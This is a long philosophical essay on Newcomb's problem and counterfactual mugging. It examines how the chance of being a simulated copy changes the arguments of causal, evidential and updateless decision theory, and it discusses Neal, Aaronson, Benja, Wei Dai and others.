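The arguments so far assume that the opaque box already holds a definite sum when the agent starts to deliberate. That is less certain if the predictor works by simulation. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) considered simulation the best example of a predictive process. To find out whether Lewis would take the thousand dollars, someone could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his situation and watch what it did. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. If the predictor needs the result before filling the real box, that box has not yet been filled when the replica deliberates.

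An agent who knows that the predictor works this way has to ask whether she is the copy or the person who will receive the money. She can't work this out from knowing that her world is the actual one, because the predictor runs the copy in that same world. The women in W11 and W22 are in different possible worlds, but the agent and her copy are both in the actual world and can both truly say so.

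Lewis did not raise this question, and he held that it is rational to take the thousand however reliable the replica is. Neal finds it strange that writers on Newcomb's problem brought up simulation several times without seeming to notice the difficulty. Lewis's verdict depends on his stated premise that nothing he does now affects whether he gets the million. That premise is false for a replica whose choice determines what goes into the box.

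### A program that receives one bit

Suppose the agent is a computer program. The predictor runs it once in advance, puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it returns "one box", and leaves the box empty if it returns "both boxes". The program then runs a second time, and the second answer determines which boxes its owner gets. Each run receives one bit of input, either "real" or "simulated". The program has no other input and no random element, so only four programs are possible.

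| Answer to "simulated" | Answer to "real" | Payoff if the bit is truthful | Payoff if both runs get "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the bit truthfully indicates whether the program is being simulated, the four programs produce all four outcomes of Newcomb's problem. The best program takes one box when simulated and both when real, which makes the prediction wrong and earns $1,001,000.

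If both runs get the same bit, they return the same answer, so the prediction is always right and the only possible payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,000. This is also true if both runs get "simulated", although the payoffs in the middle two rows then swap. The owner should want a program that takes one box when given whichever bit the two runs share.

A predictor could tell a copy of the agent that it is a copy, but its answer would reveal only what the agent does when she believes she is a copy. To predict the real agent's choice, the predictor has to give the copy whatever message the real agent will get, even if that means falsely telling the copy that it is real. A real agent who knows this learns nothing from being told that she is real.

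The message could also be truthful most of the time. Suppose the real run always gets "real", and the copy gets "real" by mistake with probability e and "simulated" otherwise. A program that takes both boxes only on "real" then earns an average of $1,001,000 − e × $1,000,000, which is more than $1,000,000 only if e is below one in a thousand.

Programs that play against each other face a similar problem. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They first let the agents watch a simulation of their own game before playing. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, an agent who sees one knows, as it would from a truthful bit, that it is real and that its choice can no longer influence its opponent. The real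 agents therefore still defect.

In their main setting, the simulated agents also watch simulations, which contain further simulations. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device refuses to simulate, so the series eventually ends. An agent is then very likely to be in a simulation whatever it sees, and it gains from defecting only if it is in reality. Cooperation can therefore be stable, for example if each agent cooperates unless it has seen the other defect in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setting is strategically equivalent to repeating the game forever. Like repeated games, it also allows less attractive outcomes, such as one agent extorting unfair terms from the other.

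### Whether either of them can know which it is

In Constructor Theory's *Newcomb’s Paradox*, the physicist Chiara Marletto tells the story with puppies and an automaton, T, programmed to get as many as possible. Box B always contains one puppy. Box A contains three if the predictor expects T to open only A, and one if it expects T to open both. The predictor learns what T will do by running a perfect simulation of it, T′. T therefore gets either three puppies by opening only A or two by opening both.

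Marletto argues that neither automaton can know which one it is. A perfect simulation has the same algorithm and inputs as the original, so if either could tell, the two would know different things and the simulation would not be perfect. T′ must therefore allow that nobody has filled the boxes yet and that its choice will determine their contents. It opens only box A so that T gets more puppies, and T reasons identically and does the same.

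The claim about knowledge is slightly too strong. Each automaton could be certain that it was T, and one would be right. Some philosophers would say that T then knows it is real, even though its reasoning and memories match those of T′. But this knowledge would not help T. If T opens both boxes because it is certain that it is real, T′ has already opened both for the same reason, and T gets two puppies.

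An automaton that is unsure whether it is T or T′ has to consider both cases. If it is T, opening only box A gets T one puppy fewer, and if it is T′, doing so gets T two more. If the two cases are equally likely, opening only A is better by half a puppy on average, so Marletto's conclusion holds. That conclusion would fail if the automaton could reasonably be more than two-thirds sure that it was T.

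The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued for one-boxing along these lines in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He also gave a reason to think that an accurate predictor must run a copy of the person. She might decide by recalling a summer camp, a disliked counsellor and a hidden candy bar, and checking whether the words have an odd number of letters. A predictor who can foresee that choice can presumably foresee anything else about her. Aaronson therefore calls the task "you-complete" and concludes that the predictor's simulation is detailed enough to be another instance of her. She can't prove that she is the original by pinching herself, because the copy pinches itself too.

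Readers of Aaronson's post replied that the predictor might need to model only a small part of a person's brain, and that people can't base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. One added that if his solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the person had heard of it and accepted it. These replies are convincing for a predictor who is usually right about most people, but Aaronson's argument is more persuasive for one who is never wrong about anyone, however oddly they deliberate. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) returns to the idea and describes the person and her simulation as two entities that are "tethered together" and share common interests.

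Radford Neal reached the same conclusion independently. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he mentions a paper he wrote on it some twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The 2006 paper also reconsiders the friend who can see into both boxes and would advise taking both. If the agent is the copy, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, Neal thinks he will advise taking only the opaque box, presumably because the friend may be part of the simulation too, in which case the box he sees into is not the one that matters.

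### Neal's calculation

In Neal's 2026 analysis, the predictor measures the participant's brain and body very precisely while she is in the examination room. It then simulates her future deliberation and the room she will be in, faster than real time, and fills the boxes before she starts to think. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a system is conscious if its states play the right roles, whatever it is made of. Under this assumption, the simulation is conscious and has thoughts like hers, so she assigns a probability of 1/2 to being the real participant. Neal also assumes that she wants the real participant to get the money even if she is the simulation.

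The table shows what the real participant receives.

| Her situation | If she takes one box | If she takes both | Gain from taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is real and the copy took one | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| She is real and the copy took both | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| She is the copy and the real participant will take one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She is the copy and the real participant will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

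Neither choice is better in every row, so the usual argument for two-boxing no longer works. Under CDT, she averages the last column:

CDT advantage of one-boxing = 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This figure does not depend on how often the copy and the participant choose alike. Under EDT it matters, because her choice is evidence about the other one's. Let R be the probability that the two choices match, which is also the predictor's accuracy. If they don't match, the real participant gets $0 or $1,001,000, depending on which of the two she is, so the average is $500,500 whichever option she takes. Then:

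EDT value of one-boxing = R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

EDT value of two-boxing = R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

The EDT advantage of one-boxing is R × $999,000, so both theories favour one-boxing. For an almost perfect predictor, this is about twice the CDT advantage. Neal explains that CDT counts only one chooser's contribution. If both choosers take one box instead of two, each contributes $499,500, for a total of $999,000. If R is 1/2, she learns nothing from her own choice about the other chooser's, and the EDT advantage is also $499,500.

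### How sure of being real she must be

The even odds are not essential. If r is the agent's probability that she is the real participant, the CDT advantage of one-boxing is

(1 − r) × $1,000,000 − r × $1,000

This is zero when r = 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%. Under CDT she should take both boxes only if she thinks her chance of being the copy is less than 1 in 1,001. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, she would need to be only about 91% sure that she was real to take both.

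A less accurate predictor might run a copy only some of the time. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails it runs a copy of the agent and acts on the copy's choice. This predictor is right 75% of the time.

Philosophers disagree about how likely the agent should then think it is that she is the copy. Halfers say that she will face the boxes however the coin lands, so she should keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it equally between the copy and the real agent, which gives her a 1/4 chance of being the copy. Thirders count three equally likely positions (real after heads, real after tails, and copy after tails), which makes her chance 1/3. CDT favors one-boxing in both cases, by $249,250 on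 the halfers' figure and by about $332,667 on the thirders'.

The same model can represent any accuracy above 50%. If the predictor runs a copy with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random, its accuracy is (1 + s)/2. Thirders put the agent's chance of being the copy at s/(1 + s), which is more than 1 in 1,001 when s is above 0.001. For thirders, CDT therefore favours one-boxing when accuracy is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for EDT in the ordinary problem. For halfers, the threshold for CDT is about 0.501.

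Cooper and colleagues explain the match with EDT by building on a theorem that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. The theorem applies when the agent's surroundings depend on her choice only through exact copies of her. In those cases, an agent who follows CDT and counts like a thirder can accept any policy that would have looked best beforehand. But CDT and EDT are still not equivalent, because a predictor who relies on a gene or a questionnaire gives the agent no such reason to think she is a copy.

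### A copy that does not care

The calculation assumes that the copy wants the real participant to be rich, although the copy will never spend the money and presumably stops existing soon after it chooses. Neal accepts that if the copy were completely indifferent to the real participant, the agent should choose as though she were real, since her choice would not matter to her if she were the copy. EDT would then favour one box and CDT both boxes, as usual.

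Neal considers such indifference bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the participant's and the copy can never be sure that it isn't her. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent, since a person who cares only about "me", and not about people who resemble her, should also stop caring about herself a minute from now, because she changes from moment to moment. An egoist can fairly reply that she will become her future self and remember today, but the copy will never become the real participant. Ordinary self-interest covers a single life, and it isn't obvious that it also covers someone else with the same memories.

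Other writers assume that the simulated agent cares about real outcomes. In a reply to a comment on the 2005 post, Aaronson says that the simulated agent's goal is still to maximise what the real one earns. Kovarik and colleagues stipulate that their simulated agents care only about their effect on the real world. Neal's 2006 paper offers a less artificial alternative, in which the agent had always meant to give the money to a worthy charity. The copy then wants the charity to have the money, even if it has no special concern for the real agent.

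The copy doesn't have to care very much. Suppose that, if she is the copy, the agent values a dollar for the real participant at a fraction c of what she would value a dollar for herself if she were real. With even odds, the CDT advantage of one-boxing is worth

0.5 × c × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000

One-boxing is better if c is more than one thousandth, so the objection succeeds only if the copy is almost completely indifferent. The usual terms of Newcomb's problem come close to requiring this indifference, because under them the agent cares only about the money she receives.

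### A copy that is not conscious

Someone who rejects functionalism might say that the simulation has no experiences. In that case, the agent can conclude that she is the real participant, because she knows that she has experiences. Neal thinks such a simulation should count as just another source of information about her, like her age or education. He would then recommend taking both boxes, though he does not argue for this.

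This requires great confidence in a disputed theory of mind. If she gives even a small probability to the simulation's being conscious, she must also give some probability to being the simulation. Halfers would make the second probability half the first, and thirders would make the two almost equal. So CDT still favours taking one box unless she is at least 99.8% sure that the simulation has no experiences, or 99.9% sure if she reasons as a thirder.

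Even if she is that sure, the simulation carries out every step of her reasoning, including the step from "I am conscious" to "I am the real participant". If the real participant takes both boxes for that reason, an accurate simulation will have returned "both boxes", and she will find the opaque box empty. Her experience correctly indicates that she is real, but she cannot use it to choose differently from the simulation. A two-boxer can accept this outcome, since two-boxers usually find the opaque box empty, but knowing she is real would not make her any richer than other people who take both.

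### Whether it is still Newcomb's problem

A two-boxer may object that the story breaks the terms of the problem, in which the agent chooses after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. Neal agrees that the terms can be read this way. His conditions require the agent to know everything about the set-up except the prediction, and an agent who may be the copy doesn't know whether she is choosing before or after the box is filled. He concludes that if this disqualifies the story, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

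Neal's reason is that other methods of prediction wouldn't have enough data. A predictor can sort people by a few traits and look up what similar people did. But to be right 99.99% of the time, it would need details of the agent's brain that nobody in its records shares, and it could use them only by working out what that brain will do. On either reading of the terms, Neal thinks one-boxers can no longer support EDT over CDT with a favourite argument, the appeal of taking one box when the predictor is almost never wrong.

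Neal's appeal to simulations explains only some of the intuitions that favour one-boxing. Many people would also take one box from a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and Neal agrees that such a predictor could reach that accuracy without simulations.

The predictor's accuracy also doesn't reveal its method by itself. Neal points out that the simulation might be excellent but a careless assistant might make mistakes when filling the boxes. If the assistant does the wrong thing 30% of the time, the predictor is only about 70% accurate, but the agent should still wonder whether she is the copy. If the copy takes one box, she raises the chance of the million from 30% to 70%. If the agent is equally likely to be the copy or the original, the CDT advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 × $400,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $199,500. If a predictor of the same accuracy used only a questionnaire, two-boxing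 would be $1,000 better.

### Three simulations and a random choice

Randomising doesn't help against a single simulation. If the participant and her copy each take one box with probability p, Aaronson calculates that her expected payoff is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. Neal shows that randomising can help if the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and each simulation and the real participant randomise independently.

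The opaque box contains the million if at least two of the three simulations take one box, which happens with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real participant's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). It is highest when p is about 0.99983, so she should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. She can then expect about $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if she always took one box. The occasional extra $1,000 adds about 17 cents on average, and the small risk that two simulations take both boxes at once costs about 8 cents.

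An agent who doesn't know which of the four she is can find the same probability. She has a 1/4 chance of being the real participant, for whom taking one box costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, and her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The CDT advantage of one-boxing is

0.75 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 0.25 × $1,000

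At p = 0.99983 this is about zero, so she has no reason to regret either result of randomising. If all the others were certain to take one box, she would do better to take both, because the other simulations would form a majority without her. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat the participant and her simulations as one person who must always make the same choice.

If she expects all the others to take both boxes, p in the formula is 0 and her own choice again makes no difference to the majority. Taking both boxes is then $250 better, so a group of two-boxers has no reason to change, and the real participant gets $1,000. The theorem that Cooper and colleagues use has the same limitation. It guarantees that CDT permits the best policy but not that CDT rules out bad ones, and in one of their examples CDT also permits the worst.

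### Agents that can be copied exactly

Under quantum physics, no one can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original, so Neal concludes that a perfect simulation of a human being is impossible even in principle. A very good simulation might still be possible if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, but he suspects that some people's choices would depend on details too fine to copy.

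An AI running on an ordinary digital computer would not have this protection, because such computers are designed so that their states can be copied. If the agent's surroundings were also artificial, with no camera or other input from outside, the predictor could run an exact duplicate on a faster computer and learn the choice in advance with certainty.

Neal does not say what such an agent should do. He thinks we may first need to decide whether two identical runs in identical surroundings produce two conscious beings or one. Anyone who answers two has to consider a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors, while anyone who answers one has to consider what happens if a few colours in one of the artificial rooms differ very slightly.

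Whether the two runs are one mind or two affects the CDT calculation in the one-bit example but not the payoffs, since two runs with the same input give the same output either way. If there are two minds, each can ask how likely it is to be the copy, and with even odds the advantage of one-boxing is $499,500. If there is only one, a single decision to one-box both fills the opaque box and gives up the $1,000, so the advantage is $999,000.

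## Predictions made without running a copy

An agent who might be a simulated copy has a reason to wonder whether she is real. But a predictor that never runs a copy might instead study her past choices, or read her decision rules and prove what they imply. In that case, anyone who is deliberating is the real agent, so she seems entitled to reason, "I am thinking, so I exist, so my world is the actual one." What she learns from this depends partly on what "actual" means.

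### How anyone knows that her world is actual

The view that "actual" works like "here" or "now" comes from Lewis's *Anselm and Actuality*, a 1970 paper on a medieval argument for the existence of God. "Actual" has the same meaning in every world, just as "today" has the same meaning every day. "This is the actual world" is true whenever anyone in any world says it, but "all worlds are actual" is always false.

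Lewis's main argument for this account is that it explains how we know our world is actual. Suppose that actuality were instead a special property that only one world had. Any feature we could point to as evidence that our world has it would also belong to worlds that lack that property. Their grass is just as green, and their philosophers are just as sure of being actual. So we would either have some mysterious way of knowing that we are actual or not know it at all. But we obviously do know it, and on Lewis's account a person knows that her world is actual in the same way that she knows she is here.

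In *Theories of Actuality* (1974), Adams uses a similar test against the theory that being actual just means being the best possible world. We can't survey all the worlds to see whether ours is the best, so on that theory we would have no reason to believe we are in the actual one.

Parsons (2013), in *Might I have been non-actual?*, points out that Lewis does not require a theory of actuality to explain how we know that we are actual. Lewis thinks it absurd to raise the question, and objects to any theory on which it makes sense. Parsons adds that doubt about whether we are actual is serious only for someone who believes, as Lewis did, that people in other worlds are as real as we are. For anyone who thinks other worlds are only representations, it is like wondering whether one is a fictional character.

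Bricker (2006), in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, believes that other worlds are real and that actuality is an absolute property, so Lewis's argument applies to him directly. He grants that some of his counterparts in other worlds have exactly his evidence but are not actual, so his evidence can't rule out his being one of them. He denies that this stops him from knowing he is actual. In his view, actual people are better placed to know such things simply because they are actual, a position he calls "epistemic chauvinism".

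He compares this to asking people who believe that sets exist how they know they aren't sets themselves. For all anyone can show, the set of a person's atoms has the same location and weight as the person. Nobody seriously doubts that they are an individual and not a set, but it is surprisingly hard to cite evidence for it.

Neither account helps an agent in front of Newcomb's boxes. On Lewis's account, her counterparts in the other rows are equally right to call their own worlds actual. On Bricker's, only the actual agent is right, but her counterparts have the same evidence, reason the same way and reach the same decision. She can learn something useful from the fact that she is thinking only if nobody would be thinking her thoughts had things gone differently.

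### Minds that nobody runs

A blogger who writes as Benja describes such a case using l-zombies, short for "logical philosophical zombies". The zombies philosophers usually discuss have normal human bodies and brains and behave like people, but they aren't conscious. An l-zombie is instead a program that would compute a person's thoughts and surroundings if anyone ran it, but nobody ever does. If someone did run it, the resulting person would say "I have conscious experiences, so I can't be an l-zombie".

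Benja doubts that there are any l-zombies, because the universe may well be infinite, and every physically possible brain would then exist somewhere. The argument depends on the universe being smaller, so that most possible minds never exist. Someone in such a universe who refused to treat her own experience as evidence that she existed would have to conclude that she was almost certainly an l-zombie. She couldn't reply that she had observed a world with simple, orderly laws, because some programs that nobody runs include memories of observing the same thing.

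Benja rejects this conclusion and defends updating, or revising one's probabilities in light of the evidence, by considering what happens if everyone does it. Real people and l-zombies all conclude that they exist. Only the l-zombies are wrong, and they have no conscious thoughts, so every conscious thought of this kind is correct. The l-zombies' mistakes are also usually harmless, because what an l-zombie would do makes no difference to the real world. They stop being harmless when a predictor works out what an l-zombie would do and acts on the result.

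This can happen with transparent boxes if an infallible predictor provides the $1,000,000 only to agents who would take one box on seeing it.

| On seeing $1,000,000 | On seeing an empty box | What she actually sees | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| both boxes | one box | empty box | $0 |
| both boxes | both boxes | empty box | $1,000 |

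An agent in either of the last two rows never sees the million, but the predictor still has to work out what she would do if she saw it. If she would reason "I can see the money and I am thinking about it, so it is really there, and I may as well take both", and act on that, the predictor leaves the real box empty, even though no one ever has that thought.

### A bet on a coin that has already landed

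Benja's own example is a version of counterfactual mugging. Vladimir Nesov introduced this problem on 19 March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. In the usual form, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

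Before the toss, the expected payoff is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 for an agent who would pay and $0 for one who would refuse. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs the agent $100 and gains her nothing. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an agent who follows CDT or EDT will refuse at that point, although she would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

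In Benja's higher-stakes version, the coin has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and Omega lets the agent choose between A, where Omega creates a benevolent AI, and B, where it destroys humanity. Omega predicted her choice before the toss. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have created the AI if it had predicted B, and destroyed humanity if it had predicted A.

| What she would choose after heads | Heads (1 in 1,000) | Tails (999 in 1,000) | Chance that humanity survives |
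|---|---|---|---|
| A | Omega creates the AI | Omega destroys humanity | 0.1% |
| B | Omega destroys humanity | Omega creates the AI | 99.9% |

Before the toss, it is far better to be someone who would choose B. But once she hears that the coin landed heads, she can save humanity for certain by choosing A. If the coin had landed tails, nobody would have heard Omega announce heads, so the mind that hears this announcement would have been an l-zombie. She can therefore reason that she exists because she is hearing the announcement, which means the coin landed heads and she should choose A. But if she would reason this way, Omega destroys humanity if the coin lands tails, which happens 999 times in 1,000.

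Benja recommends B. Benja thinks an agent who chooses it should be deeply sad, even though she was very likely to save humanity by being the kind of person who does so, because anyone conscious of making this choice is in the world where it destroys humanity. So Benja's agent updates when she forms a picture of her world and decides how to feel about it, but not when she chooses what to do.

In 2010, Benja held a more limited view, that the only reason to choose B was that the agent would have wanted to make herself someone who would choose it. To separate this reason from any other, Benja supposes that Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star system Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed tails. The agent has always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple. She therefore never had a reason to make herself choose B, so on the earlier view she should choose A.

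Benja later decided that she should choose B even in this case. If the coin had landed tails, a person with her memories of an ordinary night sky would never have existed, but Omega could still have predicted what such a person would do. This case is harder for Benja than the original because no earlier self would have agreed to the policy. The agent must consider a probability that nobody with her evidence about the sky ever had.

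Some agents may care about worlds where they don't exist, but less than they care about their own. Suppose that after tails, an agent values a dollar in the heads world at a fraction c of a dollar in hers. In Nesov's version, she should pay if c × $10,000 is more than $100, so c only has to be above 1%. If the prize were $101, c would have to be above 99%. An agent can therefore pay Omega in Nesov's version even if she cares far more about the actual world than about any other.

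### Choosing a policy before looking at the evidence

In updateless decision theory (UDT), worlds that the agent has ruled out keep the weight they had at the start. Wei Dai first described the approach in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S. Its input is a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y.

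The obvious method is to use X to work out which world is actual, and then to find the best Y for that world. Under UDT, the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs before using X at all. Tyrrell McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the expected utility of a mapping f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the ways E that events could unfold in the worlds the agent cares about. U(E) is the value of E, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E if it implements f. Let f* be the mapping with the highest expected utility. When the agent receives X, it returns f*(X). If it remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

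In Nesov's problem, the mapping "pay if Omega reports tails" has an expected utility of $4,950 and "refuse if Omega reports tails" has an expected utility of zero, so the first mapping is f*. The agent uses its input only after choosing f*. The input is that Omega reports tails and wants $100, so the agent looks this up in f* and pays. The report of tails determines which part of the policy applies, but it doesn't affect the probabilities used to choose the policy.

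The same is true of the information that this is the actual world. If the agent has that information, it is part of X, so the agent doesn't use it until it has chosen a policy. With transparent boxes and an infallible predictor, policies that take one box on seeing $1,000,000 are worth $1,000,000, and the others are worth at most $1,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the $1,000,000.

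In the forum post *UDT agents as deontologists*, McAllister explains that someone who builds an agent and keeps its earnings would want it to follow UDT, because the builder has to write the program before Omega tosses the coin and can only use the probabilities that seem right at that time. LessWrong's entry adds that an agent whose plans don't stay consistent over time has an incentive to modify itself, which can be risky. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines several versions of UDT to find conditions under which agents would keep their properties over time.

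### When updating gives the wrong answer

Benja's second argument against updating on one's existence uses a case where doing so seems plainly foolish. Omega wakes the agent in 2100 and hands her a button. If she presses it, Omega will torture her and her friends to death. Omega gives her the button only if either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that she would press it, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she wouldn't.

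Suppose both fates were equally likely and Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time. Given that she has the button, the chance that humanity has flourished is 99% if she presses it and 1% if she doesn't. If she cares more about humanity than about herself and treats her choice as evidence, she will press the button.

But humanity has a 50% chance of flourishing whatever her policy is. Her policy only affects which of the two fates leads Omega to hand her the button, and what happens to her then. An agent who would press has a 50% chance of dying without improving humanity's chances, so under UDT she shouldn't press.

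Benja also tries treating an agent's update as a change in what she cares about, so she stops caring about worlds where she isn't conscious of holding the button. This gives the same wrong answer, because she has a 50% chance of getting the button whichever policy she follows. It also requires her to assign zero value to every world where she doesn't exist. Adding the same amount to the value of every other outcome could then change what she should do, although this makes no difference in ordinary decision theory.

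The button example doesn't support Benja's conclusion that updating is hopeless in general and that agents should use UDT instead. A causal decision theorist can update on having the button and still refuse to press it, because she holds humanity's fate fixed when she compares her options. The mistake comes from treating the choice as evidence about a fate the agent can't influence. Counterfactual mugging is a more serious test of updating, because an agent who updates on the coin will refuse to pay whether it uses CDT or EDT.

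### Whether an algorithm can refer to the actual world

It is harder to imagine what a UDT agent could be thinking as it hands over the $100. In *UDT agents as deontologists*, McAllister considers several possibilities. The agent might care about all possible worlds and be content with its average result across them. It might be pleased that it won $10,000 in a world that isn't actual. McAllister prefers to say that the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there is the one its fixed, built-in function ranks highest. Such an agent resembles a deontologist, someone who judges acts by whether they are right and not by their results. The function refers to other worlds, but the agent does not have to believe that they might be actual.

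This description doesn't change how the agent behaves. McAllister finds it easier to understand an agent with strange principles than one that cares no more about the actual world than about any other. Oddly, the description implies that Omega can never make the agent worse off by its own standards, since the agent wants only to do the right thing. One reader objected that the description fits any agent. An agent that always takes the first option on a list could equally be said to care only about doing what its built-in function recommends.

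Nesov objected that a decision-making algorithm can care only about things accessible in its mind, and that the actual world isn't one of them. McAllister replied that the agent is the physical implementation of an algorithm, not an algorithm in the abstract, and that the universe is also an implementation, since not every algorithm is in fact run. Nesov answered that the actual world was still a useless concept for the algorithm, since the agent needs a way to describe possible worlds and interpret its observations, but not a label for the actual one. McAllister replied that the post was about how to understand the agent and left the formalism of UDT unchanged, and Nesov gave up.

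They were largely answering different questions. Nesov is right about how the agent computes its choice. The string X that reports tails is the same whether or not anyone runs the program on it, and so is every later step, so no step can test whether the program is running and change the output accordingly. Likewise, a program that receives "real" both as a copy and as the original can't produce different outputs in the two cases.

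McAllister's claim that the agent is an implementation can also be true. The $100 leaves an actual wallet, and an abstract function has no money to lose. If only running programs are conscious, the agent can be certain that it is actual. But the program would express that certainty in the same words whether or not anyone ran it, so the certainty can't make it choose differently in the two cases. Nesov's point therefore shows that the agent can't use its knowledge of being actual to follow one policy in actual situations and another in situations that exist only in Omega's calculations, not that it lacks this knowledge.

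### Whether an unrun program can be mistaken

One critic of Benja's argument argued that an l-zombie could never be wrong about existing. A working calculator that nobody switches on never gives the sum of 6 and 9. Likewise, a program that nobody runs never says or thinks anything, so it can't falsely conclude that it exists.

The critic's diagnosis is that Benja takes one fact from each of two different suppositions.

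| What we suppose | Is the program conscious? | Does it say "I am conscious"? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs it | no | no |
| Someone runs it | yes | yes |

No one says anything false in either row. Benja gets a mistaken l-zombie only by combining the "no" in the first row with the "yes" in the second.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant replied that pi has a googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) even if nobody calculates it, and that a decision procedure similarly has an output even if nobody runs it. The critic answered that calculating pi doesn't change its digits, whereas a program produces output only if someone runs it. Another reader noted that statisticians routinely ask what would have happened. An agricultural researcher, for example, may ask how much a plot would have yielded with a fertilizer it never received.

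"Output" here can mean either the event of a program producing a sentence or the value that a function assigns to an input. An unrun program has no output in the first sense, so the critic is right that no l-zombie makes a mistake. Garrabrant is right about the second sense, because a function has a value for an input whether or not anyone computes it. Omega needs only that value, so Benja's problem doesn't require l-zombies who have false beliefs. If the agent's way of deciding assigns A to the report of heads, Omega would destroy humanity after tails.

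So the inference "I am reasoning, so my world is actual" is correct whenever anyone makes it, provided nobody is running copies. In Benja's case it is also informative, since the agent can work out how the coin landed from the fact that she is hearing about it. Benja disagrees with causal and evidential theorists about whether the agent should act on what she has learned.

The critic also asked whether Omega could find the output without running the program. Suppose Bob says he has no software for running programs, only a tool that works out what each program would output and displays it. Alice could fairly reply that his tool does run them. If Omega follows the agent's thoughts step by step, it has probably created a copy of the agent, who again has to ask whether she is that copy.

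But a predictor can often take a shortcut. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can predict that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000 without running it. People who have read a writer's views on counterfactual mugging can similarly guess whether that writer would pay. Such guesses may be much less reliable than a simulation, but they don't have to be very good. If Omega is right with probability R, paying in Nesov's version is the better policy whenever

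0.5 × R × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 > 0.5 × (1 − R) × $10,000

This holds when R is above 0.505. In Benja's version, if Omega always acts on its best guess, B is the better policy when R is above about 0.5005. A predictor could easily be accurate enough by relying only on what the agent has written, and the agent would then have no reason to suspect that she was a copy.

### What it costs to ignore what one knows

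The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes these arguments seriously but worries about their implications. An agent who pays Omega violates what the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each of her options would yield should choose the one that yields most. Carlsmith finds this principle attractive. Someone who pays even though she knows it will leave her $100 poorer seems to be wasting money.

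Carlsmith replaces the coin with a digit of pi, which makes paying harder to justify. Before learning whether a certain digit is odd or even, Omega commits to a plan. If the digit is odd, Omega will ask the agent for $1,000. If it is even, Omega will give her $1,000,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid had the digit been odd. The digit turns out to be odd. The agent can't console herself, as she could with a coin, that paying benefits her in another possible world, because pi has the same digits in every possible world.

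An agent can also stand to lose much more than money. Suppose aliens want to conquer the world intact and will stay away if they predict that its defender would respond by destroying it. They predict that she wouldn't, and they invade. She would rather live under the aliens than die. A firm policy of destroying the world would have been the best deterrent, but following it now means destroying everything after the invasion it was meant to prevent has already begun.

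Nate Soares, one of the main defenders of FDT, denies that FDT agents pass up guaranteed payoffs. He argues that in Parfit's Hitchhiker, an agent can't reach town and then refuse to pay if the driver predicts accurately, so by paying she gives up nothing she could have had. That defence doesn't work for counterfactual mugging. An agent who refuses after tails can keep the $100 without contradicting anything she has seen, because Omega may have correctly predicted her refusal. An agent who pays therefore has to accept that paying makes her poorer in the actual world.

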